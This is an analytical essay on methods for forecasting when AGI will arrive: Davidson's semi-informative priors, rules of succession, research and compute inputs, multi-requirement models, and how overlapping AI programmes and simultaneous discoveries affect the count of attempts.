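Davidson assumed that research and computing combine as A = RᵅCᵝ, where C is the largest training run. Doubling research then multiplies technology by 2ᵅ and doubling computing multiplies it by 2ᵝ, regardless of the amount of the other input, so X = α/β. He acknowledged that without this assumption X would depend on the amounts of both and would not be well defined.

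Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from small models and measuring how much more computing the models then needed. The improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, and they judged that others in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Together these account for less than a factor of 100, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

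Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text in sequence, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Another was a change in how developers divide computing between bigger models and more training data. Extrapolated to the computing levels of 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured in doublings. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

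At 11% growth, total research doubled about 1.7 times between 2012 and 2023, so a 22,000-fold gain, or 14.4 doublings, gives X = 8.7. A gain of less than 100-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, gives X below 4. X therefore depends on how much computing is available to exploit the research. With equal weight on the two spending figures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7% with X = 8.7 and 11% with X = 4.

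Growth in computing may also have shaped which algorithms developers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithms and computing do not simply multiply each other, but suggests that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed supply of computing, they might have looked for and found improvements that work on small models. If so, small-model tests understate what developers could have achieved without more computing.

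The historical record cannot easily settle the matter, because research and computing both grew roughly exponentially over the same years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from test results. It assumes that the gains from this progress are equal at every scale and leaves a direct test of that assumption for later work. Such a test would need comparisons at very different levels of training compute.

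In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing. This measures how readily a laboratory replaces staff with computing for research when staff become relatively more expensive. Davidson's formula requires a value of 1. At zero, adding more of one input doesn't help without more of the other.

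Their first model gave 2.58, meaning that the laboratories easily replaced one with the other. Their second gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because the models measure computing differently. The first uses the raw amount, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The second uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models, and the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing.

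The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, for lack of better figures, assumed that every lab spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year. They warned that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. They also measured computing for experiments, whereas X concerns the largest training run, so neither number can replace it. Still, the results show that the value of 1 needs its own evidence.

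If research labour and computing cannot easily replace each other, a count of trials based on only one of them can be badly wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, gives an example in which computing stays fixed while research labour grows without limit, and the pace of progress levels off at about 32 times its starting value. A count of researcher-years would keep adding trials in proportion to research labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats algorithmic progress as driven by experimental computing, so a slowdown in computing also slows algorithmic progress. It describes this assumption as contestable.

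The distinction is even harder to draw once AI systems do research themselves. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory's available labour is its human staff plus as many AI researchers as its computers can run, so buying computers adds researchers. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which they thought was a safe assumption up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

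Davidson suggested combining labour and computing into a single trial as future work. His own conversion gives a rough idea of the result. With X = 5, adding the typical years from both inputs gives 352 years of failure by 2020. With a $100 million run, another 76 years accrue by 2036, and the chance of AGI by then is 10.5%. With a $100 billion run, the figures are 109 years and 14.3%. Both chances are higher than those from the separate counts, since each count leaves out progress from the other input. They are probably too high, because researchers in typical fields also got better equipment as those fields grew, and the 299 years already allow for some of that.

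The joint count also treats GPT-3 as one event. The separate counts include this one attempt twice, because its developers' work adds to the failures in the research record and its training run adds to those in the compute record. If research and computing drive a single process, the two counts are not independent pieces of evidence, even when they agree.

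## The view that there are no attempts to count

All of these counts give the earliest AI research some chance of producing AGI, but critics of the method say it had none. The IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of 1957, performed roughly 10,000 floating-point operations a second and would have needed about a trillion years to do the computing that trained GPT-3. Researchers in 1957 also lacked most of the ideas that later systems use. On this view, they were doing work that others would build on, not making attempts that could have produced AGI, so their failure is almost no evidence about anyone's chances sixty years later.

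A rule of succession fits some of the history of the light bulb better than the rest. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and the rule suits those tests fairly well because each was short and separate and might have worked. But inventors had been making electric lamps for decades before Edison, and their chances depended on improving batteries, vacuum pumps and electrical theory. In ancient Greece the chance of making a working bulb was zero, however many people tried. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to give every year of that longer history the same chance of success.

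Defenders of a constant chance can point to the equal-odds rule, a pattern researchers have described in which each paper in a scientist's career has about the same chance of making an impact. They can also say that AGI is a goal rather than a particular design, so any design that works would count, including one found by luck. But "impact" here covers any success, such as later citations. A steady chance of writing a useful paper doesn't imply a steady chance of reaching one goal chosen in advance, which may require hundreds of useful papers first.

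The philosopher John Norton argues more generally, in his material theory of induction, that no rule of induction is valid everywhere and that facts about a subject must license each inference within it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, people can expect all bismuth to do the same, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. A few samples of wax don't support the same conclusion about all wax, because waxes are mixtures of many kinds. By this standard, Laplace's rule needs some fact about AI research that makes one year resemble another. De Finetti's theorem doesn't supply that fact, because it applies to people who already judge the trials exchangeable, and someone who thinks success was hopeless in 1957 doesn't judge them that way.

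Conditions outside research change too. A hostile government might restrict the field, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to a breakthrough. A forecaster can add such possibilities to a model but can never be sure the list is complete.

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his work, Davidson calls the constant chance unrealistic. He also accepts that counting failures is a poor method where people can measure progress directly, as with the number of transistors on a chip. He defends it for AGI as a way to forecast without judging how far the field has come. In reply to the objection, he suggests starting the count later, for example in 1966 if AGI was out of reach for the first ten years. He concedes that this only partly helps, because the chance would rise gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966.

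### Several requirements

A fuller answer is to model how achievements accumulate, since AGI may need several separate ones, such as human-level vision, planning and use of language. Davidson applied a separate rule of succession to each requirement and assumed the requirements were independent, so the chance of meeting them all is the product of the separate chances.

Take two requirements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. The chance of meeting one of them within t years is t/(99 + t), so the chance of meeting both is

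(t/(99 + t))²

In the first year this probability is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the original model. Within ten years it is 0.8%, compared with 3.2%. Within 100 years it is about 25% in both models, because Davidson chose the 1/100 to make them agree there.

The two-part model gives a 15.4% chance of AGI within 64 years and a 20.0% chance within 80. For someone who knows that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is therefore

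(0.200 − 0.154)/(1 − 0.154) = 5.4%

The original figure was 4.2%. Requiring two achievements raises the forecast because the 100-year chance stays fixed at 25%, so probability moves from the early decades to later ones. With 100 requirements, the figure reaches 6.9%. Each requirement must then be very easy, with about a 42% chance of success in its first year, to keep the 100-year chance at 25%.

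Without that constraint, extra requirements lower the forecast. If AGI needs two achievements, each as hard as Davidson originally thought AGI was, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 falls to 1.4%, and if it needs three, to 0.4%. Davidson kept the 100-year chance fixed because the past technologies behind his 1/300 probably had several requirements too, and because he had already set that figure low to allow for AGI having unusually many. A forecaster who hasn't made that allowance should lower the 100-year chance before using Davidson's model.

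The choice of a 100-year period also matters. Suppose AGI has 100 requirements, and the forecaster matches the two models over 500 years instead, starting from a first-trial probability of 1/1000. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 0.1%, compared with 1.5% in the original model. This forecaster believes AGI needs so many independent achievements that a century of work had almost no chance of completing them. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident of this in 1956, but reasonable to give it some weight.

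His sequential model, in which researchers can finish at most one step a year, is closer to the critics' view. With ten steps, AGI cannot arrive in the first nine years, and its yearly chance of arriving takes about fifty years to exceed the original model's.

### When people know what is missing

In both models the forecaster never learns how many requirements remain. The forecast falls sharply if the forecaster knows that several remain. Davidson worked out a case where researchers had tried and failed for 64 years to meet each remaining requirement. He applied Laplace's rule, which optimistically gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, to each requirement separately.

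| Requirements still unmet in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

These figures don't depend on how many requirements there were originally. If researchers had met 997 out of 1,000, the chance of meeting the last three by 2036 would still be 0.8%. Independence here means that success with one requirement is no evidence about the difficulty of another, so the forecaster looks only at the 64 failures to meet each remaining one. Davidson used the example to show how strong the independence assumption is.

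The opposite assumption is that all 1,000 requirements are equally hard. If three remain unmet after 64 years, the unmet share has fallen by about 9% a year. At that rate, each of the three has a 77% chance of being met within the next sixteen years, and the chance that all three are met is 45%. This is probably too optimistic, since the last three are likely to be harder than average. The 0.8% estimate uses the same record, and the two differ only in what the forecaster assumes about the unsolved problems based on the solved ones.

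Another doubtful assumption is that work on every requirement began in 1956. In cumulative research, people often cannot start on one problem until they have solved another. If researchers had spent only five years on the last three requirements, Laplace's rule would give each a chance of 16/22, or 73%, by 2036, and all three a chance of 38%. After so short a record, the result depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, and setting it at 1/100 for each requirement would lower the joint chance to 0.2%.

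### Ten estimates multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things they thought had to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. They estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities instead of using a rule of succession.

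| Event by 2043 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
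| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product of the estimates is 0.4%. Unlike a count of failures, this method lets the forecaster use evidence about particular obstacles, and readers can see which estimates they reject. The lowest estimate is 16%, for the cost of running AGI, and raising it to 100% would raise the product to 2.5%.

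One objection is that people who divide an event into many stages tend to underestimate its probability, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and estimated his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his odds at the sixth should be much better than even. Similarly, a world that already has cheap AGI able to learn faster than people would find it easier to design robots and build chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their estimates to allow for this, but such a world is hard to imagine fully when choosing a probability.

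Small errors of this kind have a large combined effect. If each of the ten estimates moved halfway to 100%, the product would rise from 0.4% to 12%.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that every item is necessary. The essay concerned AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, while Davidson's AGI only has to match humans at cognitive tasks, at no greater cost. It would not need robots, and perhaps not a massive expansion of chip production either. Without those two items the product is 1.4%, and the first three items alone give 3.8%. Davidson's calendar count, starting at the end of 2022, gives 21/386, or 5.4%, for AGI by 2043. Much of the apparent disagreement thus comes from the definition of AGI and the allowance for disasters.

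### Dropping the trials

Davidson's most ambitious reply was to keep his formula and give up the idea of trials. In 1956, before any failures, his central assumptions gave a chance of

299/(299 + n)

that AGI would take more than n years. A forecaster can adopt this curve directly as a view of how much time AGI needs, without believing that each year has a constant chance of success. The same works for research or computing, where n measures the total input. Statisticians call this family of curves beta-geometric distributions.

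The curve gives an 82.4% chance that AGI takes more than 64 years and a 78.9% chance that it takes more than 80. The difference, 3.5%, is the probability that it arrives between 2021 and 2036. Dividing by 82.4%, because 64 years have already passed without AGI, gives 4.2% again. This calculation doesn't require learning about an unknown p, and the critics' objection to a constant chance no longer applies.

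But the constant chance was also the reason for choosing this curve, and Davidson acknowledged that the choice is "unmotivated" without it. He argued that this matters little because other reasonable curves, with inputs chosen in the same way, would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

In one test, he kept the first-year chance fixed and let the probability fall more slowly over time. With a first-year chance of 1/300, a constant known annual chance gives 5.2%, and a flat curve, in which every year has the same share of the total probability, gives 5.3%. With a first-year chance of 1/100, he reported 15% and 16% respectively, compared with 8.9% from his own curve.

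The figures for the flat curve are too low because they give the share of the original probability that falls between 2021 and 2036 without adjusting for the years already past. At 1/100 a year, a flat curve puts 64% of the probability before 2021. The next sixteen years contain 16 points of the remaining 36, or 44%. This is almost five times the 8.9% from Davidson's curve. At 1/300 the corrected figure is 16/236, or 6.8%, which is still within a factor of two of 4.2%.

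Davidson would reject the 44% because a flat curve at 1/100 makes AGI certain within a century, and he thought flat curves suited only people with good reason to believe in such a deadline. His claim holds up better if every curve must give a 25% chance within the first 100 years. A flat curve then gives 4.8% for 2036. If the chance of success by year t grows as t², because later years are more promising, the forecast is 6.4%.

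The claim fails if the early decades were almost hopeless. Suppose the chance of success by year t grows as t¹², reaching only 0.006% by year 50 but 25% by year 100. The forecast for 2036 is then 1.6%, less than half of Davidson's, and nearly all of the 25% falls in the twenty years after that. This curve is close to what the critics believe about AI research, so their objection still matters if they are confident about when the hopeless period ends. Davidson excluded such curves because he thought a forecaster in 1956 could not have known that a particular period would be special.

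### What the inputs have to do

For the curves that Davidson considered reasonable, the 100-year chance almost determines the forecast. Spreading 25% evenly over a century gives a 4% chance in any sixteen-year period, close to the 4.2% from his formula. The argument then has to justify a 100-year chance of 25% rather than 5% or 60%, and the mathematics of succession is no help with that.

The same curve could describe the search for the philosopher's stone. Davidson considered whether his method would assign such events too high a probability, and answered that they would have different inputs. No serious scientific field is trying to make the stone, people began looking for it long ago, and it is much more likely than AGI to be impossible. He gave a similar answer about other AI milestones, since the formula treats a chess grandmaster program and a superintelligent system alike unless the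 forecaster chooses different inputs for them. He admitted that his judgements might be too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI.

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with those that make readers search for assumptions scattered throughout. The difference matters for Davidson's forecast because a reader can accept all the algebra and still reject the result over a single input.

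Davidson dealt with disagreement about inputs by averaging across them. For his central forecast, he gave initial weights of 30% each to the counts of years, research and computing, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI was most likely to arrive by 2020. For example, a forecaster who begins with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 ends with weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. This forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

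An average doesn't show how much the versions disagree. A forecaster would give a 50% chance of heads to both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, despite knowing far more about the first. In 2015, Samantha Leung and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, proposed a decision rule that keeps the separate probabilities. For each option, the rule calculates the expected loss under each version from not having chosen the best alternative, then multiplies it by that version's weight. It selects the option whose largest weighted loss is smallest.

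Suppose preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Four forecasts are certain that AGI is far away, a fifth is certain that it is near, and all five have equal weight. Preparing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value will not prepare. But preparing is at most 1 worse than the better choice under any forecast, while not preparing is 2 worse if the fifth forecast is right. Since the weights are equal, Halpern and Leung's rule recommends preparing.

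## Whether overlapping programmes count once or many times

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey that found 45 projects trying to build AGI. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 in a new survey in 2020. A year like 2020 contains 72 trials if each project makes its own attempt, but it may contain little more than one if all the projects depend on the same ideas, data and machines.

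Davidson does not need to decide whether overlapping programmes count once or many times, because he defines a trial as either a calendar year or a 1% rise in total research, however many projects are running. But these counts work only if projects overlap about as much in the future as in the past, and about as much in AI as in other fields.

### Two ways for attempts to depend on each other

The rule of succession assumes that all attempts have the same unknown success rate, so the outcome of one changes the estimated chance that another succeeds, even if the laboratories share nothing else. With Davidson's central inputs, if one laboratory fails, another's chance falls from 1/300 to 1/301. If the first succeeds, the other's chance roughly doubles, to 2/301.

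Several attempts may have a shared cause, a condition that makes them fail or succeed together. If no chip on the market is fast enough, for example, ten laboratories will fail for the same reason. One laboratory's result then helps a forecaster predict the other laboratories' results, even if the forecaster already knows the success rate. The rule of succession would treat the ten failures as separate pieces of evidence, although they all result from the same missing chip.

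The 3SUM problem in computer science, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, is an unusually clear example. A known method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes notes from two years earlier on why experts thought no substantially faster method existed. One reason was that many people had looked for one and failed.

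About 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a substantially faster method for any of them would give one for all. People who failed on every problem in this group were therefore testing a single possibility. They still made more than one attempt, because each problem gave them a different way to look for a faster method.

### When overlap cancels out

A constant amount of overlap does not change the forecast if the starting odds allow for it. The following example uses Davidson's formula and central inputs, though he did not work it out himself. If AI research has always followed a single line of work, the forecast for 2036 is the familiar 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

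Now suppose there have always been five distinct lines and there always will be. The record contains 320 failures, and the next sixteen years contain 80 trials. If each trial keeps a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast rises to

80/(299 + 320 + 80) = 11.4%

This increase comes entirely from a higher starting probability. Five trials at 1/300 each give the first year of research a chance of about 1/61. Davidson's 1/300 was for a whole year of work in a field, and many of the past projects it was based on also had competing teams. To keep the first year's chance at about 1/300, the forecaster has to give each line a starting chance of 1/1500. The forecast is then 80/(1,499 + 320 + 80), or 4.2% again.

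The forecast changes if the number of distinct lines of work changes. With one line until 2020 and five afterwards, there are 64 failures and 80 future trials, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 80/443, or 18%. If five lines merged into one at the end of 2020, there would be 320 failures and 16 future trials, with a first-trial probability of 1/1,500. The chance would then be 16/(1,499 + 320 + 16), or 0.9%.

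More generally, let c be the number of distinct lines after 2020 divided by the number before. The forecast is close to

16c/(363 + 16c)

| Distinct lines after 2020, compared with before | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| One fifth as many | 0.9% |
| Half as many | 2.2% |
| The same number | 4.2% |
| Twice as many | 8.1% |
| Five times as many | 18% |

Whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind make one attempt or two therefore matters only if rival groups overlapped more, or less, in earlier decades.

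The same is true when a trial is a rise in research. Jones's model of technological progress originally included an exponent, λ, on the number of researchers, to allow for people duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. Total research, adjusted for duplication, then grows about half as fast in both AI and the typical field that Davidson used for comparison. The ratio of the two growth rates stays the same, so his research-based forecast stays at 8%. If λ were 0.5 in AI and 1 elsewhere, the forecast would fall to 5%.

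### A ceiling on what more programmes can add

A shared cause limits how much extra programmes can raise the forecast. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that some necessary condition holds, such as affordable hardware of the right kind. When it holds, each programme has an independent 2% chance of producing AGI that year. When it doesn't, all of them fail. A single programme then has a 0.1% chance of success in any year. The table compares these programmes with ones that have the same 0.1% chance each but succeed or fail independently.

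| Number of programmes | Yearly chance of AGI with a shared condition | Yearly chance with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 63% |

With ten programmes, the shared condition hardly matters, because two would rarely succeed in the same year. With a hundred, it cuts the yearly chance of any success by more than half. Further programmes add almost nothing, since that chance can never exceed 5%.

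The condition also changes what people can learn from failure. If one programme fails, the probability that the condition held that year drops from 5% to 4.9%. If a hundred fail, it drops to 0.7%. The forecaster can then be nearly sure that the condition was missing, but has learned very little about whether the programmes had good ideas, because even good ideas would have failed without it.

### The effective number of attempts

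The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information as a set of overlapping ones. In the example, 100 overlapping programmes have the same yearly chance of at least one success as 44 independent ones. Ten overlapping programmes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of overlapping programmes is equivalent to more than 51.

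Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem. Interviews with ten people from one village usually reveal less about a country than interviews with one person from each of ten villages, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. If k people in a group have answers with an average correlation of r, their effective number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

When the correlation r is 0, each person counts fully, and when it is 1, the whole group counts as one person. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 people count as about nine, and a group of any size counts as at most ten.

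The formula is only a rough guide for AI. In the example above, the correlation between any two programmes' results is about 0.019, which looks negligible, but the formula reduces 100 programmes to the equivalent of 35 independent ones. The correct number for calculating the chance of at least one success is 44. The formula gives a different number because it measures how precisely a sample estimates an average, whereas the forecaster wants to know whether any programme succeeds. A low correlation can also hide strong dependence when success is rare, because most pairs of programmes both fail whether or not they share a cause.

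Reliability engineers, who study how often backup systems fail together, have models that fit the question better. In the beta-factor model, a fraction of each component's failures come from a shared cause. Suppose a power station has two emergency generators and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 925 attempts, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of those joint failures. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at random and each component then has a separate chance of failing. This model has the same structure as the example with the 5% condition, but with breakdowns instead of successes.

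Engineers can estimate the shared part from many years of records at many power stations. Forecasters can't do the same for AGI because no programme has succeeded yet, so there is no record of how often two succeed together. They have to base their estimate on what the programmes share, or on how often AI developers succeed together on other problems.

### What AI programmes have in common

The largest laboratories share methods, data, suppliers and staff. Most of their language models are transformers trained on large amounts of text from the public web. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main AI chips of both Nvidia and Google, so a halt in its production would slow almost every laboratory. Staff carry ideas between employers; for example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Baum's survey also found that many AGI projects were linked through shared staff, parent organisations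 or collaborations.

Developers can also copy abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's and Meta's models that it had trained on the output of its own R1 model. A forecaster who counted these as new attempts would be counting much of R1's training again.

Research groups that use the same model overlap too. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas. A reader of the same post pointed to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer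 science. A thousand such agents may be copies of a few models, in which case they would share any blind spots those models have.

Tests of language models suggest that such blind spots are common. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved.

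These results show that finished models resemble each other, but they are weaker evidence that attempts to build AGI do. Two laboratories could have models that make the same errors today and still be working on different ways to fix those errors. The 60% figure therefore cannot simply replace r in the formula for effective attempts.

The forecast depends more on whether overlap has increased over time. In the 1980s, some researchers wrote rules by hand for expert systems, others trained small neural networks, and others built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Baum's 2017 survey still included brain simulations and hand-designed models of human thinking alongside neural networks. Since then, most of the money has gone to systems similar to today's language models. If only the number of distinct lines mattered, this would put c below 1 and the forecast below 4.2%. But the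 line that now dominates has far more researchers and computing power than any earlier one, which c leaves out. A forecaster could reasonably believe both that the field has become less varied and that each year's attempt is now larger.

### Simultaneous discovery

Successes that arrive together are evidence of a shared cause. In the earlier example with 100 programmes, suppose at least one succeeds in a given year. The chance that another succeeds in the same year is 69% if the programmes share the 5% condition, but only 5% if they are fully independent.

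Different people have often made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had studied. Of these, 179 involved two people or groups and 51 involved three. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have been made only once because other researchers stopped when someone else published first. On this view, a discovery becomes likely once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and several people are then in a position to make it.

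But simultaneous discovery doesn't require the discoverers to influence each other. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. By chance alone, some men would reach for the same apple, in roughly the pattern that Merton found for discoveries.

| People or groups reaching the same result | Merton's cases | Expected from Price's apple-pickers |
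|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

Chance alone does not explain the last row. Some discoveries seem to have been much more accessible than others, although historians may also be more likely to notice a discovery that six people made. The good fit in the other rows also depends on something shared, because all the men are reaching into the same tree at the same time. Nobody could have come up with the theory of natural selection in 1600. The apple-pickers are independent only once the apples are within reach, just as the programmes in the earlier example are independent only once the condition holds.

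### The double results of autumn 2026

On two occasions in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved the same famous problem within weeks or hours of each other. In October both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 claim about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis said that the time every method needs must grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's method the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

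In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The proof concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying together one number from each row and column. The determinant is the same except that half the products have a minus sign, and there are fast ways to compute it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that the permanent of an n × n table needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

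Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that the company's model found the core of the method on October 16, without human input, and that OpenAI's work was independent. OpenAI's paper is dated October 25. The hypothesis both companies refuted had stood for 27 years. If each company had an independent and constant chance of refuting it, averaging one success in 27 years, the chance that one would succeed within nine days of the other's success would be about 1 in 1,100. The obvious explanation is that the chance had risen because both companies had recently built models capable of this kind of work, using similar methods and similar amounts of computing.

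The publication dates make the coincidence look closer than it was, though, because companies choose when to publish. Anthropic released its 3-SAT paper only after OpenAI had announced its own result, eleven days after Anthropic's model had found the method. In November, Anthropic published first. A Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), put the gap between the two releases at about four hours. A company that already has a proof has good reason to publish it as soon as a rival does, so the short gap is weak evidence of when either model found its proof.

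Some coincidences were also likely because the companies tried so many problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI solved 372 major open problems in a release on October 6, fewer than 10% of those it had given its system, so the full list must have contained more than 3,720. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic both tried the same 3,720 problems and each solved a random 372. They would have about 37 solutions in common by chance, so two famous double results are not surprising.

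A proper test would compare every problem that both companies tried, including their failures. If they had 200 solutions in common instead of 37, their successes would clearly be linked. Even that would not show that they shared methods, because two unrelated companies would both tend to solve the easier problems. The rule of succession already allows for this kind of dependence.

Aaronson thought, from an early reading, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs that VP ≠ VNP looked similar. Both compress a calculation and then use diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme mathematicians had developed with this problem in mind. But 张 reported differences at some key steps, and the lower bounds also differ. Anthropic's grows roughly as 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's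 as 2 to the power (log n)^(5/4). The proofs look like related work by separate groups. The similarity could come from similar training, or the problem may have had only one accessible solution.

A team can also help a competitor without intending to. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, recounts that on September 8 OpenAI announced it had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on this problem for a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to anaguma (2024), in *anaguma's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions. If something like this did happen, the two efforts would not count as fully separate.

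Copies are easier to deal with. Within days of OpenAI's 3-SAT paper, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. There were then four refutations of the hypothesis, but because the two new ones were responses to a known result, they are almost no evidence of how often independent attempts succeed. Likewise, if one company built AGI and three others followed within a year by studying its system, a forecaster should not count four successes.

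### Why rivals may deserve separate counts

Other results from 2026 suggest that rival laboratories can differ a lot even with similar technology. In August, Google DeepMind improved the best known method for multiplying large tables of numbers. It lowered the exponent, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the tables, to 2.37117. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes how OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no lower exponent is possible. Someone who treated the two companies as a single attempt would have taken DeepMind's small improvement as a sign of what AI could do with this problem, although OpenAI went much further two months later.

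Other famous results came from only one company's models. Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the computer-checked version, which runs to 17.4 million lines. Such results are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, for the reason Merton gave. Once one company has published a proof, its rivals have little reason to finish theirs, so some near-ties go unseen.

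There is an economic case for expecting differences between designs to matter. In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that an organisation facing great technical uncertainty should often begin several designs at once, learn from the cheap early stages, and then drop the weaker ones. This helps only if the designs can fail for different reasons, since ten identical designs would provide no more protection than one.

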